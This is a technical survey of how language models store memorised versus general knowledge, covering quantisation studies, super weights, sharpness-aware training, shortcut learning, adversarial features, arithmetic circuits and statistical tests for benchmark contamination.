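*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in three language models with 9,696 questions. The models kept at least 93% of their original accuracy when the library bitsandbytes rounded their weights to either 8 or 4 bits.

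| Facts recalled correctly | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.2% |

The losses varied by type of fact. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B still correctly named every capital and every country's largest city, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on companies' chief executives and from 39% to 32% on people's mothers. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit also preserved accuracy on largest cities and reduced it most on chief executives, although the method for selecting what to remove was completely different. There were exceptions, such as a small gain in accuracy on which instrument a musician plays.

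Some of the other results probably reflect the rounding method or the model files more than memory. Another 4-bit method, GPTQ, cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 25.2%, and even accuracy on capitals fell to 79%. In a separate test of two-step questions, two rounded versions of Llama3-8B were about three times as accurate on the first step as the original. Both were ready-made files from the same outside publisher, so they may have differed from the original in more than the rounding.

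Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied which individual facts models lose. In their main experiments, they rounded activations to 4 bits and left the weights unchanged. This disturbs the same calculations as rounding weights, but the errors change with every input. They asked four models 2,000 trivia questions without source text, and measured how widely known each fact was by how many other models could answer the question.

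At its best 4-bit setting, each model got 139–164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 44–58 right that it had previously missed. Each model lost 43–51% of the correct answers that none of the other three had given. Of the correct answers that all four models had given, three models lost 6–9% and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19%.

Models lost rare facts more often than common ones even when the original model had been similarly confident in both. Sathyanarayanan and Xu grouped the facts by the original model's confidence in the right answer, because a small disturbance might more easily change an answer the model was less sure of. Within each group, the models lost 38–56% of the facts no other model knew and 9–12% of those all the others knew. In a statistical model that included both confidence and how many other models knew the fact, each additional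 model that knew it cut the odds of losing it by more than half, while confidence made little difference. This is good evidence that rare facts depend on something more easily disturbed, though it doesn't show what that is.

Random noise removed the same kind of fact as quantisation. Llama-3.2-3B had answered 777 questions correctly. It got 506 of these wrong with random noise added to its weights, and 227 wrong with a poorly tuned quantiser whose error was the same size as the noise. Perplexity was nearly the same in both cases, at 8.94 with noise and 8.84 with the quantiser, so a developer who checks only perplexity can miss a large loss of rare knowledge.

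Rounding the weights to 4 bits as well lowered accuracy further, by varying amounts. On one of the two question sets, the drop grew from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 7.5 to 9.3 in Gemma-2-2B.

### General abilities can break too

A tiny change to the weights can ruin a model's grasp of ordinary language, so memorised content is not the only fragile content. Yu and colleagues (2025) identified super weights, individual weights whose removal makes a model nearly useless. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting the listed weights to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B. Three other models also collapsed.

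Super weights matter for practically all examples. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes every time. A memorised passage depends instead on directions that matter for few examples.

Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect in five other models, but they had picked the weights in those models by size alone and may have missed super weights.

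Training only 100 to 8,192 of the largest weights in the OLMo models on science questions lowered accuracy to about 25%, no better than guessing among four options. But in OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. General ability evidently depends on how these few large weights are set relative to the rest of the network.

Setting a large weight to zero changes it much more than rounding does, but rounding can also destroy a general skill if its errors line up. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. They used random tokens so the models couldn't rely on anything memorised. Rounding the activations at a single point in the network to 3 bits left 0.1% of the original accuracy, while random noise of the same size left 68%.

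Rounding turns many small activations into zero at once and so deletes part of the signal, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Keeping the size of every rounding error but randomising its sign brought accuracy back to 70% of the original. The formula for expected damage treats errors as uncorrelated, so it can't predict this kind of failure. Developers can apply a rotation before rounding to spread a few very large activations evenly over all the others. Far fewer values then round to zero, and at an average of 3 bits the models kept 98% of their accuracy.

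### Training determines what is fragile

Two models can be about equally capable but differ in how well they tolerate rounding. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat minima, where nearby weights also have a low loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the slope there, then returns to the original weights and uses that slope to update them.

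In a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss on held-out text by 0.14 after standard training and by 0.08 after SAM. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and in those models SAM reduced the damage by a factor of two to three. SAM also made the models less sensitive to random noise in the weights.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only late in training. They took OLMo-2 1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued training for 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual method. Before rounding, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 40% less performance when rounded to 4 bits.

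Loss on held-out text mostly reflects general ability, so these results show that general ability can also depend on precise weight values and that training can reduce this dependence. Watts and colleagues did not measure recitation separately. SAM might protect memorised passages as much as everything else, in which case a flatter model would leak more training text after rounding.

Training directly with rounded weights has a stronger effect. In *pQuant*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a layer's output would change if they set each weight to zero and adjusted the others to compensate. In a late layer of a 16-bit LLaMA-3 model, a small share of weights was far more sensitive than the rest. In BitNet, a model trained with 1-bit weights, sensitivity was almost uniform. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this uniformity limits what 1-bit models can learn, and their design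 keeps 4–5% of the weights at 8 bits. A 1-bit model can store at most one bit per weight, but it has no finely set weights to disturb, so any passage it has memorised must be stored more coarsely.

Memorised content can survive severe rounding, as it did in Tamamori's associative memory, a network that recovers a complete stored pattern from a damaged version. The network had 100 neurons and stored 300 patterns of random +1s and −1s, so there was no rule to learn. Recall was still perfect with 2-bit weights, but accuracy dropped markedly when Tamamori instead deleted the smallest 10% of the weights.

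The distribution of the weights explains both results. Most weights were near +3 or −3 and few were near zero, so rounding hardly changed their pattern, while deleting even a small one usually removed a weight that mattered. But 2-bit rounding destroyed recall completely under a different setting that brought the network close to its capacity limit.

The network keeps the stored patterns themselves, unrounded, and compares each input with all of them, whereas a transformer language model has to hold the text in its weights. Each of the network's weights links one pattern to one neuron, so it has to encode little more than whether that neuron should be +1 or −1. The example therefore refutes the general claim that memories need high precision, but it doesn't show how lower precision affects the passages a language model has memorised.

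### Raising the temperature

Rounding offers only a few degrees of damage, and it disturbs all the weights that share a set of allowed values about equally. *Dmitry's Koan* proposes a finer method, called tempering in the section on generalisation. This method randomly chooses weights that are near the trained ones and give a slightly higher loss, then tests what the model can still do.

Langevin sampling finds such weights. Each step moves the weights a little downhill on the loss and then adds random noise. After many steps, the sampler visits a set of weights w with a frequency proportional to

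e^(−loss(w) / T)

where T is the temperature. At a low temperature the weights stay close to the minimum. At a higher one they wander further and the average loss rises. Some directions hardly affect the loss at all, so the sampler also needs a weak pull towards the trained weights to keep it from drifting away.

Along a direction with average curvature h, the mean squared movement is T/h, so the weights move furthest in directions that barely affect the average loss. This should expose memorised examples better than equal noise in all directions does. In the earlier network with 1,000 examples, the private direction has a curvature of 200 on one memorised example, and the shared direction has a curvature of 2 on every example.

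| | Private direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature | 0.2 | 2 |
| Equal noise: mean squared movement | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Equal noise: rise in the memorised example's loss | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Tempering at T = 0.001: mean squared movement | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Tempering: rise in the memorised example's loss | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Tempering: rise in the average loss | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

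Noise of equal size raises the memorised example's loss 100 times as much in the private direction as in the shared one. With tempering, the ratio is 1,000, because noise in either direction raises the average loss by T/2, but in the private direction the whole increase falls on a single example.

A researcher could map a model by testing recitation, rare facts, common facts, arithmetic and reasoning separately at a series of rising temperatures, and recording the average loss at which each ability falls to, say, half its original accuracy. The temperature sets the loss precision at which one studies the model. As a natural cut-off, *Dmitry's Koan* suggests counting a behaviour as general if it survives when tempering raises the model's loss by as much as the gap in loss between that model and the best available one. It warns against using earlier training checkpoints for the same purpose,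 because a network often learns less general behaviours first.

This proposal has no experimental results, and it would take more compute than fine-tuning but less than retraining. Like average curvature, it would also misclassify rarely used skills as memories and much-copied quotations as general knowledge. The loss can also be misleading, because some transformers can lower it just by making their largest logits larger, without learning anything new.

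### The local learning coefficient

The same sampling gives an estimate of how many weights a network effectively uses. Consider all the weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this set, roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss curves along only one weight, with curvature h, it stays within ε of its minimum while that weight moves by no more than √(2ε/h), so the volume is proportional to ε^½ and λ is ½. Each further weight with ordinary curvature adds ½, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A weight adds only ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power of its movement, because the valley is then flatter at the bottom.

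This connects the coefficient to description length. Halving the tolerated rise in loss shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits. Rescaling a layer changes the raw curvature but not λ, because it multiplies the volume by a constant and doesn't change the exponent.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The estimator, which *Dmitry's Koan* credits to Lau and colleagues, uses Langevin sampling:

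λ ≈ (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights) / T

Each weight with ordinary curvature raises the average loss by T/2 and so adds ½ to λ. If sampling at T = 0.001 raises the loss by 0.05, λ is about 0.05/0.001 = 50. A valley with 100 curved weights has the same λ, regardless of the network's total number of weights.

The estimate depends on the temperature, which is usually set to T = ln(n)/n for n training examples, or about 0.0002 for 50,000 examples. This choice comes from a theory of the errors caused by finite data. *Dmitry's Koan* argues that other sources of imprecision, such as the randomness of training, may matter more, and recommends also measuring λ at a temperature matched to the gap between the model and a better one.

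The estimator also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss. Training of large models often stops before reaching one, and the estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss. The estimate also depends on the number and size of the sampling steps and on how strongly the sampler is pulled towards the trained weights.

Finally, λ is one number for the whole network, or for whichever weights the sampler varies. Two networks can have the same λ even if one's weights encode a rule and the other's encode a list of passages, so only the behaviour tests at each temperature can distinguish them.

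## When does a prediction rest on a brittle feature?

A model can fail after a small change to its input without having memorised anything. It may have learned a brittle feature, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but stops predicting it when someone removes or reverses the cue. The experiments so far mostly disturbed weights and activations, but in this section "fragile" means easily disrupted by changes to the input.

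### A stored example or a brittle feature?

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can label most of them correctly from the background alone. It will also do well on new pictures with the usual backgrounds, but it will call a cow on a beach a camel. A network that has memorised one picture of a cow on a beach will label that picture and its near copies correctly, but this may not help it with any other cow on a beach.

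Language has similar misleading cues. In the MultiNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation word such as "not". It would then misjudge "The museum is closed on Mondays" followed by "The museum does not open on Mondays".

Memorisation and reliance on a brittle feature require different tests. Retraining the network without one picture shows whether it had memorised that picture, but hardly affects its reliance on grass, which it also learns from thousands of other pictures. A tester has to change the background and keep the cow to detect that reliance. An ordinary test set won't reveal it, because the cows there stand on grass too.

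Cues like these are called shortcuts. Bayat and colleagues cite *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, for the point that networks can learn simple explanations that work for most of their training data. They also mention networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

### Brittle features that really predict

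An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the alterations often change cues that really predict the label. Earlier work tended to treat such failures as accidents of high-dimensional inputs or limited training data.

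"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of label × feature is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input.

Suppose each picture is reduced to two numbers, one for shape and one for texture, and its label is +1 or −1. Shape equals the label in 90% of pictures and its opposite in the rest, so shape times the label averages 0.8. Texture is always a tenth of the label, so texture times the label averages 0.1, or 1 after multiplying by ten to match the scale of shape. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore favours texture. But if an attacker can change each original number by 0.2, the average for shape falls to 0.6 and the scaled average for texture falls to −1, because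 0.1 becomes −0.1 before scaling.

To find out whether real pictures contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. They first trained a robust network on pictures altered at every step to raise its loss as much as possible. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a truck. They then adjusted the truck's pixels until the robust network's last layer before the output gave almost the same values as it did for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". Only the features that the robust network uses can predict the labels in the new set, because the truck was chosen without regard to the label.

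They made a non-robust training set in the same way, but used an ordinary network to guide the changes. The pictures in this set still tended to look like the truck. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test pictures.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, attack of size 0.25 | Accuracy, attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
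| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Against attacks, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust training set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust training set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 pixel values changes each by only about 0.009.

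Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when only the data was changed, so part of the vulnerability comes from the features available in the data. But this network was still far less robust than one trained against attacks.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to classify real pictures from brittle features alone. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had memorised random labels, scored about 10%, so memorising the labels can't explain the 63.3%. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures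 of the new class.

In a harder version, each class had a fixed replacement label, so all frogs might be labelled "horse". The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Brittle features also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures with fixed replacement labels. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

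### What the replies change

The alterations might also have strengthened some robust features of the new class. Goh estimated this leakage in a 2019 reply and found that it could produce a small amount of test accuracy when the new labels were random. This leakage can't explain the 43.7% accuracy, because in that experiment the robust features lead to wrong answers.

In another reply, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks. A new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them either. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist and claim only that brittle features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that a network relied on a brittle feature. Better evidence would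 be that the same alteration fools separately trained networks, or that a new network can learn the class from altered pictures.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether brittle features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone. Good accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes doesn't show that a network can do this.

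### How memorised exceptions protect a shortcut

A network that recognises camels by the sand behind them should eventually make errors in training, because some training photos show camels on grass. Bayat and colleagues show how memorising these exceptions can prevent the network from learning from them.

Their simplified version of the cow-and-camel task gives the network three kinds of input. One number represents the animal and always indicates the right label, apart from slight noise. Another represents the background, which matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The background number is five times as large as the animal number, which makes it easier to learn. The remaining numbers are random and differ from one example to the next, like incidental pixels in a photograph.

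A weight's slope is proportional to its input. At the first training step, the background's weight therefore grows by 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for every 1 that the animal's weight grows. The background's input is also five times as large, so the background contributes 20 times as much as the animal to the network's answer. The network is soon right about the 90% of examples with the usual background and wrong about the rest.

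Without the incidental numbers, the network can correct its remaining errors only by giving more weight to the animal. It did so in the experiment and then generalised well. When the incidental numbers were included, the network could instead memorise each exception by its random pattern. Once it gives a memorised camel a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss for that example is only 0.01, so further training on it teaches the network little about what camels look like. New camels on grass have different incidental pixels, so the network classifies them as cows.

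Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier trained on a very large dataset with a tiny penalty on large weights. The classifier labels every training example correctly but labels new examples by their background, so its accuracy on them is 50% in the simplified task. The proof requires enough incidental numbers to keep the examples' random patterns from overlapping much, and a background signal strong enough for the classifier to learn it first.

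This doesn't contradict Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples, which requires coupling, meaning that memorising an example also changes the model's predictions for similar ones. If the model memorises a camel by its incidental pixels, its predictions for similar camels on grass don't change.

The amount of incidental detail also affects how well a network generalises. In a small regression task with errors in the training targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the size of the random numbers attached to each input. When the numbers were very small, the network learned the true curve and used them to store the errors, which did little harm to its predictions for new inputs. When they were ten times larger, the network relied on them instead of learning part of the curve, and its predictions for new inputs were worse. Without any random numbers, the network had to bend the curve through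 every wrong target and failed to generalise.

### Training on what the network can't yet predict

Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training (MAT), which uses predictions for each example from networks that weren't trained on it. They train two helper networks on random halves of the data and have each predict the labels of the other half. The helpers tend to learn the shortcut but can't have memorised the examples they predict. They then calibrate these predictions and add their logarithms to the main network's logits during training.

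Suppose the helpers rely on the background and give the usual animal a probability of 0.9. Before the main network has learned anything, the added term gives a camel on sand a probability of 0.9 and a camel on grass 0.1. The slopes are then 0.1 and 0.9. Since 90% of the pictures have the usual background, the two groups push equally hard:

usual background: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

unusual background: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

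The two groups push the background's weight in opposite directions, which cancel out, but they push the animal's weight in the same direction, so the network learns about the animal first.

Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Waterbirds contains images of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and gender is the misleading cue. In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, such as water birds on land.

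| Dataset | Ordinary training, average / worst group | MAT, average / worst group | Best competing method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% | 90.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% | 88.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% | 70.3% |

Like MAT, the competing methods in the table trained without group labels, but all the methods used them on a separate validation set to choose the final model. Without those validation labels, MAT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments dropped to 68.1%, while a competitor reached 72.2%. MAT also lowered average accuracy on three of the four datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would often have kept the model that relied on the shortcut.

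After ordinary training on Waterbirds, estimated memorisation scores were higher for birds on unusual backgrounds than for other birds. After MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the scores come from an approximation to retraining, and MAT may have reduced memorisation and improved accuracy without one causing the other.

The experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are much smaller than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how often those models rely on shortcuts. The problem should remain, because cross-entropy still rewards any cue that predicts the next token. More varied training data contain more exceptions to a shortcut, but a larger model can memorise more of those exceptions. The stronger effect probably differs from cue to cue, and a tester can find out which it is only by changing the cue.

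### Wrong labels create weak spots

Memorising wrong labels can also make a network easier to attack, even if its ordinary accuracy hardly changes. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier has stored ten wrong labels, each in an interval 0.0001 wide. Only 0.1% of new inputs fall into these intervals. But if the intervals are well apart, an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 in either direction can push about 20% of inputs into one of them.

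This calculation doesn't predict the size of the effect in a real network, because a picture has thousands of dimensions and the nearest mislabelled picture may be too far away for a small change to reach. Garg and colleagues found that the loss curves more sharply around mislabelled pictures, which is consistent with the calculation, but they measured curvature at the training pictures, not at new ones.

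Overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples, because networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' altered pictures learned something that held for new pictures. Correcting wrong labels would remove the weak spots they cause but leave the brittle features in place.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A skill can also be fragile without depending on stored examples or misleading cues. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit damaged arithmetic, but this did not establish whether the model had memorised sums or calculated them with a specialised mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for something in between, a "bag of heuristics" made up of many narrow rules.

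They studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They copied activations from one prompt to another and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance on a given operation.

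Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as the first number being even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one rule promotes 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes 140 to 160, only 158 fits all three.

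Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums that the rule covered, and by less on other sums. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match a particular sum, brought accuracy close to zero. This happened even at the earliest training stage where the model did arithmetic well, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

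The results count against simple recall, because each neuron responds to a pattern that many sums share. They also count against a reliable general algorithm, because the rules have gaps. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers may fail to respond to 226. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, enough neurons matched the sum, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower than for sums it got right.

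The researchers defined the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as following one if the overlap was above 60%. A systematic method could therefore look like a collection of unrelated rules when examined one neuron at a time. The models also represent numbers of up to about three digits as single tokens, so the findings may not apply to models that process each digit separately.

### Evidence for a more systematic method

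*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a more orderly mechanism in GPT-J, one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the points for two numbers into the point for their sum, and later layers turn that point into an answer. The paper claims that two other models use the same method, based mainly on evidence that they also represent the sum as a helix.

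Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for several kinds of question. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. They also copied activations from month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

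Much of the computation takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups that track the sum on circles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the circle of length 10 gives a remainder of 2, as it would for 12 or 32. The longer circles distinguish between these candidates. The shorter ones separate neighbours such as 22 and 23, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of length 100 but 180 degrees apart on the circle of length 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

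This may partly reconcile the two accounts. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 seems to implement an isolated rule, but it could also be part of the group of neurons for the circle of length 10. Memorised sums do not easily explain why the model reuses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

So far, the evidence for a systematic method covers only addition, and the 28 neurons come from one layer of one model. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. They regard circular representations as only part of the mechanism. A model could therefore add systematically but multiply with a looser collection of rules.

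## How far from its training examples does a skill still work?

A model that adds with a systematic method should handle sums it has never seen, unlike one that has only memorised sums. A tester can measure how far a skill extends beyond familiar questions by changing them step by step and recording where accuracy falls. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it shows which inputs the model handles but not where the skill is stored in its weights.

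### Drawing the map

The tester starts with questions that are, or probably are, in the training data, such as those from a popular benchmark (a standard set of test questions). For each question, she writes variants that are equally difficult but increasingly different from the original. She plots the model's accuracy on the variants against how different they are from the original, then repeats the test with questions written after the model's training ended.

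| Variant | Example | Answer | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya has 12 apples and buys 3 bags of 5. How many apples does she have? | 27 | – |
| Reworded | Maya adds 3 bags, each holding 5 apples, to the 12 she already has. What is her total? | 27 | Clarity |
| New numbers | Maya has 47 apples and buys 6 bags of 8. | 95 | Size of the sums |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Two of her apples are green." | 27 | Whether the question is ambiguous |
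| New rule | The original, with all numbers written in base 9 | 28 | Number of steps, amount of practice |

Developers rarely publish their training data, so the tester often can't check directly whether a model has seen the original examples. An extraction test can show that it has, but the test can also fail on examples the model was trained on.

Choosing only originals that the model answered correctly causes a different error. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any question of a certain kind, familiar or not. It scores 100% on the chosen originals by construction and 80% on the variants, so the tester sees a 20-point drop even though the model has memorised nothing.

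Distance from the training examples has no natural scale. A model may handle new numbers more easily than new wording, even though new numbers look like the bigger change. A variant may also be in the training data itself, because textbooks and websites contain many versions of the same problem.

When a tester alters a problem, its difficulty is the hardest property to keep fixed. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that many variants in GSM-Plus, a benchmark of altered school mathematics problems, change the underlying computation and need new answers. Accuracy may drop on such variants only because they are harder. A tester can check this by giving the original and altered problems to people, or to a model that has never seen the originals.

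New questions prevent exposure only for a while. LBPP's developers released its 161 new Python programming problems in July 2024, and any model trained since then may have had them in its training data. New questions can also differ from the old ones in topic or difficulty, so testing with them also requires a comparison model.

### Is a 12-point drop evidence of memorisation?

Suppose a model answers 90% of 500 originals correctly and 78% of 500 variants. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

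√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% range is about 7.5 to 16.5 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error bars of this standard kind are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They are a reasonable approximation for 500 questions but not for 50.

This formula treats the originals and variants as unrelated. If each variant comes from one original, the tester can count the pairs instead:

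| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 375 | 75 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 35 |

With these counts, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, because questions that are easy or hard in both versions no longer add noise. The 75 questions that the model solved only in their original form are the place to look for memorisation. Some of these probably changed by chance, since the model also solved 15 questions only as variants.

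The tester still has to find out how much harder the variants are. A comparison model that never saw the originals drops by 4 points on the same questions, which leaves about 8 points to explain by familiarity. But the comparison has an error of its own. If that model went from 84% to 80%, the standard error of its drop is 2.4 points, and the standard error of the remaining 8 points is

√(2.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.3

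The 95% range for the effect of familiarity is then about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Adding a comparison model removes a bias but makes the estimate much less precise. Pairing the questions for both models would recover some of the lost precision.

Subtracting 4 points from 12 also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They might instead reduce the odds of a right answer by the same factor. The comparison model's odds fell from 84:16 to 80:20, or by about 24%. The same reduction would take the tested model from 90% to 87.3%, so difficulty would explain only 2.7 points and leave 9.3. Neither assumption is clearly right, and both are unreliable if the comparison model is much weaker than the tested model, for example because it makes more mistakes with large numbers.

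The ideal comparison model is one trained in the same way on the same data, but without the original benchmark items. The calculation then resembles counterfactual memorisation, but for a whole benchmark instead of one example. Such a comparison model is usually unavailable for large commercial models.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, and made each into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 50 new versions of the 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them. They also made versions with one or two extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant statement.

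| Accuracy | Originals | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
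| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in the test questions lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

The columns with extra conditions are weak evidence for this, because those questions are harder. Even if a model has no gaps in its reasoning, getting each operation right 95% of the time means it gets three in a row right 86% of the time and six in a row 74% of the time.

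The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed has drawn statistical objections. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 5.9 points lower on the 50 variant versions of the test than on the original questions, and its scores on those versions had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 scores differed from the original score, they treated the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions. The average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so on their test the drop is about 12 standard errors. If the originals are treated as one more version of the test, their score is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

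*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, compared each model's scores on the original questions and the variants, using a test that allows for error in both. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, despite quite different scores on the original questions. There was weak evidence of a general drop in groups of seven models from different families. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions.

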